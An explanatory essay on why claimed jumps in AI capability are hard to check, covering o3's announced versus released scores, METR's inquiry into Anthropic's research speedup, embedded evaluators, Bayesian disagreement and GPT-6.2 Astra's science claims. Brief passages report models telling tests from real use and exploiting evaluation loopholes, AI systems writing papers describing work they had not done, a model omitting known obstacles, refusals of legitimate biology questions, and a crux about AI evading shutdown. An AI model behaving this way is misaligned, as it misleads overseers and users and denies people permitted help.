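The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so outsiders still couldn't test Mythos but could test a rival with some of the same abilities. Marcus may have been right about general progress even if Mythos was a large advance in hacking.

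Even people with access to the model could not check some of Anthropic's evidence. The company had published a survey in which employees reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. Without them, readers could not tell whether employees had carefully estimated the value of their work or quickly guessed how much faster they felt.

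### The o3 that OpenAI announced and the one it released

Outsiders with access to a released model may still be unable to repeat the developer's test, because the developer may have tested something other than that model. This problem had already come up in early 2023, when the team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its launch. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) before it could reliably judge the launched model's risks.

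OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case. OpenAI announced this reasoning model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Its December results on two benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1, drew the most attention. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, of which earlier models had solved less than 2%. ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, requires the solver to work out a rule from a few coloured grids.

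| Benchmark | o3 as announced | o3 as released |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, tested by OpenAI | about 10%, tested by Epoch |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, tested by ARC Prize | 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, tested by ARC Prize |

Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computation on FrontierMath. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. Any of these differences could lower a score even if the model stayed the same.

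OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3, which it had tuned for chat and other products, was a different model from the one tested on ARC-AGI-1 in December. Every released version also used less computation than the December version, which OpenAI had trained on some of ARC's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize ran the tests both times, so OpenAI had not made up the high December scores, but customers could never buy the system that achieved them.

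People who followed the December announcement had good reason to believe that AI could now do these things at some price. Anyone who expected the same performance from the product was disappointed, and outsiders could not measure the difference for four months.

Another problem with the FrontierMath result was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and early versions of Epoch's paper did not mention this. Epoch disclosed the funding on the day OpenAI announced o3, and many of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark learned about it only afterwards. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set that Epoch was preparing. The two organisations had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

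Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer that can see the problems could benefit from them without training on them, for example by choosing the model version or settings that score highest on them. Readers in December had assumed that FrontierMath was independent of the companies it tested. They needed to know about the funding to decide how much weight to give a score that only OpenAI had measured.

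### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The hardest claims to check are those about models the public has never seen. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi, METR could use benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, internal surveys and about 15 interviews, among other sources. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report.

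METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae. If the pace has doubled, then without using AI, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

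In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling. The two results are closer than they sound. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, thezvi notes, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR calculated 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure were 1.8, Anthropic would be right that its pace had not doubled, and METR would be right that it had roughly doubled. It also takes time to establish whether the acceleration is sustained, because a few strong models in a row could be luck.

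Still, METR was more worried than Anthropic had been in public. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

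### What readers have to take on trust

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged in the report that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. By contrast, Sato wrote in a comment on METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 that none of the redactions there had affected the conclusions.

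Readers have to trust METR and Anthropic about several things. The calculated speedup depends partly on three internal models that no outsider can run. Their training finished between July and October, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may therefore exaggerate the improvement in messier work. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

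The public has even less evidence about the cause. In informal polls on Slack, staff reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

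Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. His argument is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or weak evidence.

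There are still some reasons to trust METR. According to thezvi, it had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its expectations. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic's August risk report publicly. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the public version. These facts suggest that METR is honest, but honest experts can misread ambiguous data, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the data they had.

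A second group with the same access could check METR's interpretation without Anthropic having to publish anything, but this would probably be slow. METR's investigation covered only one company and took 11 weeks, about as long as GPT-6 Astra lasted before OpenAI replaced it.

### Academic studies trail the frontier

University researchers usually don't need a developer's permission to publish, but by the time they publish, the models they tested are often far behind the best ones. To measure this gap, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched for papers from January 2022 to March 2026 that mentioned language models, and identified 18,574 that evaluated one on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law and education. They then compared the tested model's ECI score with that of the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

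The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, this is about nine months of progress, and the time it takes to publish a paper adds to the delay. Old models account for only part of the gap. Some researchers also chose a cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.

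The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not state when the tests were run, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate those dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully, but the estimated dates may also have made the overall gap look too large.

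The gap has been growing by about 4 points a year. Faster progress at the frontier could widen it even if academics haven't become slower. A model nine months behind the frontier would have trailed by 4.5 points when the frontier advanced by 6 points a year, and would trail by 10.5 now that it advances by 14.

Researchers can reasonably test an older model if they say so clearly, but about half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21% of the papers on reasoning models disclosed anywhere in the full text whether reasoning was switched on, and only 2% disclosed it in the abstract. A doctor who reads that "AI fails at diagnosis" may not learn that the researchers tested a cheap model from the previous year with no tools.

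Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. Some failures may persist in all later models. But their results show why a sceptic who cites a recent paper and an enthusiast who cites last week's launch may be describing systems released a year or more apart.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot fix

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its staff, which removes some of these obstacles. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started working this way. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it can't publish everything that matters for safety.

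Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content. McCandlish described the acceleration study as separate from this arrangement. Stricter limits on redactions would have helped that study's readers considerably.

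Embedded evaluators can test a model before its release and compare it with the version customers get, which would have exposed a gap like o3's much sooner. They can also examine models the company never releases and ask staff about results that look odd.

Not every evaluator gets these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is at that level.

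Six people also can't examine everything in a large company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the arrangement but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He compared it unfavourably with bank supervision, in which large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers can't repeat an evaluation if the evaluators can publish only their conclusion.

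Even with access to a model, outsiders can't be sure it will behave normally during a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Evaluators who have training records and internal logs have a better chance of noticing this than outsiders who see only the answers, but they can still miss it.

The new arrangement is also mainly about risk. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't commit METR to checking the benchmark table at the next launch. A customer who wants to check whether a new Claude model beats its rival by five points will still need tests from groups such as Epoch or Artificial Analysis.

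Independence is the hardest part to guarantee. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its main work depends on that company even if it receives no money. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them, so they could decline to invite back a group that embarrassed them. Kelsey Piper suggested, with thezvi's support, that Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted report itself, which would not require the company's consent.

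## Why do informed observers draw opposite conclusions from the same results?

People who have seen the same result can disagree about whether the test that produced it was any good. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. To know whether an instrument works, you need to know what result it should give, but when nobody knows the right result yet, you need a working instrument to find it.

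His best-known case is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that these waves had made heavy metal bars in his laboratory vibrate. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They could say Weber had mistaken noise for a signal, and he could reply that their detectors were bad. A good detector would register the waves if strong enough ones were reaching the Earth, but the physicists disagreed about whether they were.

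Scientists usually try to resolve such a dispute by calibrating the instrument, which means testing it on a signal of known size. Physicists gave the bar detectors small electrical pushes and checked whether the pushes registered. Collins argues that this need not have ended the dispute, because Weber could have denied that an electrical push acts on a bar the way a gravitational wave does.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration lets physicists check an instrument independently of how they interpret its results (Perovic 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). Weber's critics also had other evidence, such as his report of simultaneous signals from two detectors when the data came from times four hours apart. By 1975, physicists agreed that he had not substantiated his claim, according to Nautilus' *Gravity waves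 and neutrinos*. Collins answered that he had never called the critics irrational. Franklin's and Collins's positions are compatible, since calibration can break the circle, but only for people who accept that the test signal is enough like the real one.

OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. The model had done well in mathematics and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI suspected the test. Someone who considered those successes narrow could have taken the same score as evidence that the model couldn't cope with anything unfamiliar. When a score is surprisingly high, sceptics are the ones who suspect the test.

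Testers can calibrate benchmarks too. The GSM1k paper, for example, checked that people found the new problems no harder than the old ones. To learn how much leaked answers raise a score, a tester could train a copy of an old model on the answers and measure the gain. A critic could reasonably object that a deliberate leak in an old model may not work like an accidental one in a frontier model. The tester could answer much of that objection by repeating the experiment with a stronger model.

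### One score, two conclusions

Observers can accept every number in a launch table and still disagree about how likely a model would be to achieve those numbers without being much better. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, the more likely an observer thinks this is, the less the results should raise their confidence that the model is much better.

Suppose two observers both think there is a 30% chance that a new model is a real jump in ability. Both expect a high benchmark score with probability 90% if the jump is real. The first thinks that without a jump, the model would have a 20% chance of scoring that high. The second has seen many contaminated tests and puts this chance at 80%. The model then gets a high score, and the first observer's probability that the jump is real becomes

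(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

The second observer uses 0.8 instead of 0.2 and gets 33%. Both observers started with the same opinion of the model, but now the first thinks the jump is probably real and the second thinks it probably isn't.

Next, someone runs a held-out test that both observers trust. They agree that the model has a 90% chance of scoring high if the jump is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, so a high score is nine times as likely with a real jump as without one.

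| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 30% | 30% |
| After a high benchmark score | 66% | 33% |
| After a high score on the held-out test as well | 95% | 81% |
| After a low score on the held-out test instead | 18% | 5% |

Either result on the held-out test brings the two observers' estimates closer together. A high score on a second trusted test would put both estimates above 97%, provided its errors were independent of the first test's.

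Before anyone runs another test, the two observers would do better to argue about the 20% and 80% figures than about the model. They could check what share of earlier models that turned out to be no real advance had still scored high.

### How the same evidence can push people apart

In that example, the first high score makes both observers more confident, though the second only slightly. But sometimes the same evidence moves people in opposite directions, which psychologists call belief polarisation.

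In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read about two invented studies. One supported the claim that the death penalty deters crime, and the other contradicted it. Supporters came away more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't. Lord and colleagues blamed an irrational bias in how people processed the evidence.

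Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that people who reason correctly could react in the same way. In their example, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that mistaken experts let their opinions influence their studies, so she can attribute the study that contradicts her belief to bias, but bias is a less likely explanation for the one that supports it. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, reading both studies raises her belief from 80% to 88%. Bob has the opposite opinion on both points, and his belief falls from 20% to 12%.

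Opinions about a company's honesty can have the same effect. Suppose a company announces a breakthrough but lets no outsider test the model. Two observers agree that an honest company would refuse outside tests with probability 80% if the jump is real, because the model might be dangerous, and 20% if it isn't. They also agree that a dishonest company would refuse with probability 20% if the jump is real, because it would want to show the results, and 80% if it isn't. Both initially give the jump a 30% probability, but one is 90% sure that the company is honest and the other is 90% sure that it isn't. After the announcement, the first gives the jump a 55% probability and the second 13%. A second such announcement would move them to 71% and 7%. Readers who had only Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview were in a similar position.

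Jern and colleagues don't claim that this is what happened in 1979, only that the results don't prove that people were irrational. Studies with similar designs have had mixed results:

- In 1992, people who drank no coffee became more convinced that it caused a disease after reading conflicting studies, but heavy coffee drinkers did not change their minds.
- In 1997, conflicting studies about stereotypes of homosexuals pushed people's general attitudes apart, but not their factual beliefs.
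- Experiments in 1995 and 2009 found polarisation among people with strong opinions but not among people with weak ones. The models that Jern and colleagues built cannot explain this difference.

Some polarisation probably comes from motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to support what they would like to be true. In the first example, the second observer believed before the launch that weak models often score high, whereas a motivated reasoner decides this only after seeing an unwelcome score and would have praised the same test if the model had failed it.

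The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a limit to explanations like Jern's in *Rational Polarization*. On the standard Bayesian account, people cannot rationally expect their opinion to move in a particular direction on average. The first observer in the table expects a high score with probability 41%, which would take them to 66%, and a low one with probability 59%, which would take them to 5%. The probability-weighted average is 30%, where they started. So someone who knows in advance that every launch will leave them more sceptical is not following the standard rules. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to give up some standard assumptions to defend it.

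### "AGI has arrived"

On 6 September 2026, three days after GPT-6 Astra launched, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Astra's results on ARC Prize's puzzles were among the most impressive at the launch. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize. But ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reported.

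Huang and Knoop could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because much of the AGI dispute is about definitions. The working paper *Why They Disagree* divides the premises of arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang had already declared AGI in March, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. A definition that required only being good at certain tasks would also include chess programs.

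Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* quotes a much stricter definition, "the point where you can trust the output without checking". By that standard, Epoch's tests on its own staff's work count heavily against Astra. UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports that Gary Marcus responded to Huang and Brockman by asking for a clear definition and convincing evidence that Astra met it.

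Enthusiasts often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic names a task AI cannot do, a model does it, and the sceptic names another. ARC-AGI can look like an example, because ARC Prize has produced a new version each time models mastered the old one.

Sceptics answer that no single test was ever the goal. A benchmark stands in for a broader ability, so if a model can pass without that ability, the benchmark has a weakness. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that definition, making new versions of the benchmark is the way to find out whether AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize has not moved the goalposts by doing so.

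This answer justifies writing a new test, but not ignoring the old result. If failure on ARC-AGI-3 would have counted against Astra being AGI, success has to count in favour, at least a little. A sceptic who accepts every failure as evidence but blames every success on a flaw in the test can only become more sceptical. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they settle for a weaker definition of AGI as soon as a model meets it.

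### What each side has to gain

Almost everyone who comments on a launch has a stake in whether the model is judged a breakthrough. A breakthrough helps developers attract customers, investors and staff. But developers also have reasons to play a model down, since evidence of dangerous abilities can lead to regulation and expensive safeguards. *AI發展是否走到轉捩點* (葉, 2026) reports that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on the industry to slow AI research and deployment voluntarily. A cynic could call even this advertising, because warning about a model's power implies that the model is powerful.

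Chip sellers gain if people believe that more computation will keep producing better models. Nvidia's revenue for its latest quarter was $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centres, according to UNIAN. Huang mentioned in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 would soon be running. Investors who own shares in AI companies also profit from optimism about AI progress, while those who have bet against these companies profit from talk of a plateau.

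Critics have reputations and books to defend. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because human intelligence comes from a complex system that no mathematics can model adequately. They attribute much of the benchmark evidence to contamination, faulty tests and gaming. No score can change the mind of someone who gives AGI a probability of exactly zero, because Bayes' theorem leaves a probability of zero at zero. But Landgrebe and Smith accept that not every high score is contaminated, and that language models are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output, so results could still change their minds about what a particular model can do.

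Safety advocates get more attention and funding when people find a new model alarming. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noted that if advocates are right, they are among the most important people in history, which makes it harder for them to judge their own arguments. Some advocates also fear that talk of breakthroughs speeds up the race between companies, which gives them a reason to play results down. Evaluators have interests too. ARC Prize, for example, would lose much of its purpose if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

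A speaker's motive affects how likely they would be to make a claim if it were false, but it doesn't make the claim false. Huang would probably have praised Astra whether or not it was AGI, so his post is weak evidence that it is and no evidence that it isn't. Statements against the speaker's interests, such as the unflattering findings in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, deserve more weight.

### Eight weeks of discussion about AI risk

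If motives and misunderstandings caused most of the disagreement, patient discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate a question together. Participants examined whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

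The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

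The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the worried group's change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so lack of understanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well.

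Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calculates that, averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

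Individual participants expected to change their minds more than this suggests. At least half of each group had found a question that would be quite informative for them. For example, a question about that informative might have a 20% chance of lowering a worried participant's forecast from 25% to 6%, and an 80% chance of raising it to 30%. But the groups found different questions informative. The worried participants cared most about whether researchers could make AI systems safe, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

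Progress in many AI capabilities would not have changed either group's views much, so even a benchmark result that everyone trusted would have done little to settle their disagreement. Both groups already thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

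Disputes about a single launch should be easier to settle than this one, because they concern a model that already exists and because the institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly about the distant future. Other adversarial collaborations have had more success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% reported that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar wrote that the joint studies had shown when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did.

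## How should a claimed jump be assessed, and what evidence would settle it?

People who disagree about a launch can still agree on how to check it, preferably before they see the results. The procedure below starts with the checks that take the least effort, because many claims turn out to be smaller once someone writes down exactly what is being claimed.

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false. Nobody can refute "a generational leap", but "GPT-6.2 Astra solves more of these 100 new problems than GPT-6 Astra" could turn out to be wrong.
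2. Name the baseline and the settings. The baseline is the model on the other side of the comparison, including its exact version, since GPT-5.5 is easier to beat than GPT-5.5 Pro. The settings include the harness, the reasoning effort and the scoring rule.
3. Look for results that are both held-out and independent. A test can be one without the other. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet made public, so a model can hardly have memorised them. But OpenAI runs the test itself, and 21 results are very few. An outside group that reruns a public benchmark has the opposite problem, because it is independent but can't rule out leaked answers.
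4. Compare the models at equal cost, and check that the difference is larger than the error bars.
5. Compare the gain with the trend, using a trend line that someone drew before the release.
6. Ask how many attempts there were, including attempts at other problems that nobody announced.
7. Look for evidence from use, ideally finished work judged by someone who would have to accept or reject it.
8. State a probability, and name one result that would raise it and one that would lower it.

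Someone who only wants to choose a model for their work can skip most of this and compare the candidates on twenty of their own tasks.

### Which evidence settles which claim

Different claims need different evidence. A record overall score, for example, does not show that a model has improved at everything. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI score, 166, and a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

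| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence often offered instead | When the decisive evidence usually arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | An outside group runs both models in the same harness at matched cost and publishes the result for each task | The developer's launch table | Days to weeks |
| Broader ability | Gains on several new or held-out tests from different makers | A large gain on one benchmark, or a higher average | Weeks to months |
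| Faster progress | Several records in a row above a trend line drawn in advance | One score above the trend, or a comparison with a much older model | Six months to a year or more |
| More useful work | A randomised comparison of what people finish with each model, judged blind | Testimonials, estimates of time saved, or the share of requirements met | Months, often after a newer model has come out |
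| First of its kind | A checked result, a search for earlier ones, and a record of human help and failed attempts | A video or an announcement | Days for a proof that a computer can check, otherwise months or years |

These times are approximate. ARC Prize can test a model by launch day if it gets early access. New records refuted the claim of a plateau about four months after GPT-5's release.

### Is GPT-6.2 Astra the best model for scientists?

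OpenAI wrote in November that it believed GPT-6.2 Astra was "the best model in the world for scientists". Each part of that phrase has to be defined before anyone can check the claim. "In the world" has to mean models on sale, because companies also have unreleased ones, such as the version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Scientists" includes both people who work entirely on a computer and people who work at a laboratory bench. "Best" could refer to test scores or to the research scientists do with the model.

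There are at least two reasonable ways to restate the claim. The narrow version is that, of the models on sale at the launch, Astra scores highest on tests of scientific work done on a computer. The broad version is that a typical scientist would produce a larger amount of sound research with Astra than with any other model on sale.

OpenAI supported its claim with two benchmarks on which Astra set new records. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra scored 9 points higher than OpenAI's older model, GPT-6 Astra. The other benchmark was the Vals Science Index, in which models interpret real biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. Both records support the narrow version of the claim, but the 9-point gain alone doesn't, because a model can improve a great deal on its predecessor and still rank second.

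Independent results for the narrow version are mostly favourable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) confirmed on launch day that Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science. But Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on CritPt (physics reasoning), HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) and factual accuracy. Astra would probably do better in a comparison at equal cost, since OpenAI's models gave the best results for the money at most price levels. A laboratory with a small budget might therefore prefer Astra even in physics.

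*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks Astra first. On its benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, materials science and chip design, Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 16.4%. The difference is about six tasks, so it could be chance. thezvi noted that Astra's gains were mostly in the science-heavy fields. He also reported a record on TasteVal, which is meant to test judgement about experiments, but warned that some answers may have leaked.

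The biology results are less favourable. Gemini 4 Neon did best on the biology tasks in GDPx, which Kan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more often. They published a second ranking that leaves out the fields where safety filters interfere, and they consider either ranking defensible. For a claim about scientists, the refusals should count, because a biologist whose legitimate question is blocked has to use something else.

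GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results are mixed even when refusals are left out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model answered about 61% of the questions on a virology test correctly, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and about the same as Claude Opus 5.5. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio concluded that these mixed changes did not amount to "a distinct step change".

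The main evidence on chemistry is OpenAI's own *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, which introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems from published research on potential medicines. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit and GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI tested only its own models, so the result can't show that Astra is better than Claude or Gemini. The models may also have seen the source papers in training. GPT-6 Astra earned 95% of the credit for reconstructing molecules, but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their properties, which is closer to the decisions chemists have to make. OpenAI acknowledges that the test doesn't establish whether models can discover drugs.

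Laboratory experiments would be better evidence, and OpenAI has some. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets. However, specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. OpenAI also says that an internal research model, not the one it sells, matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks. Beating specialised models would not show that Astra is better than Fable.

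The broad version depends on whether the research is sound, and the most relevant test used Astra's predecessor. The business news site Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University study in which nine AI systems each attempted 15 open problems set by specialists from US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' requirements, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work the systems had not done.

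Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the honesty check, compared with six from GPT-5.6 Sol, four from Claude Opus 5.5 and none from Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence in favor of OpenAI's models. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra may also have lost some of this advantage. OpenAI discloses in its system card that the model leaves out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Artificial Analysis found that when the model lacked the answer to a factual question, it guessed 59% of the time. A scientist can work around both problems by checking everything, but checking uses up some of the time the model saves.

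The enthusiastic users in thezvi's collection mostly work on mathematics and other logic-heavy problems. One recommended Astra for hard science and engineering, but only with another model supervising it to keep it from getting lost in details. OpenAI's Noam Brown wrote at the launch that he was most excited to see what discoveries people would make with it, but evidence of such discoveries was still missing.

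Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Anyone could run Claude and Gemini on MedChemBench if OpenAI shared the problems, and the Carnegie Mellon team could repeat its study with the November models and a different judge. AstaBench, a set of science tasks from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is already open to everyone. Ai2 (2026) reports that the agents in its first round of results did reasonably well at searching the literature and running code, but much less well at turning an idea into finished research. Results for Astra and Fable on those longer tasks would be better evidence about the broad version of the claim than another short test.

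On the evidence available in early December 2026, a probability of about 75% seems reasonable for the narrow version of the claim and about 40% for the broad one, though 40% is still high for one model among several serious candidates. The most informative next step would be a trial in which research groups are randomly assigned Astra or a rival, and other scientists judge the results without knowing which model each group used. Suppose Astra would have an 80% chance of winning such a trial if the broad version is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A win would then raise the estimate for the broad version from 40% to 73%, and a loss would lower it to 14%.

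### Does it help to state predictions in advance?

A prediction prevents people from choosing the standard after they have seen the result. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. He gave Marcus ten-to-one odds and will donate $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will donate $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage should have been at least 91% confident of winning.

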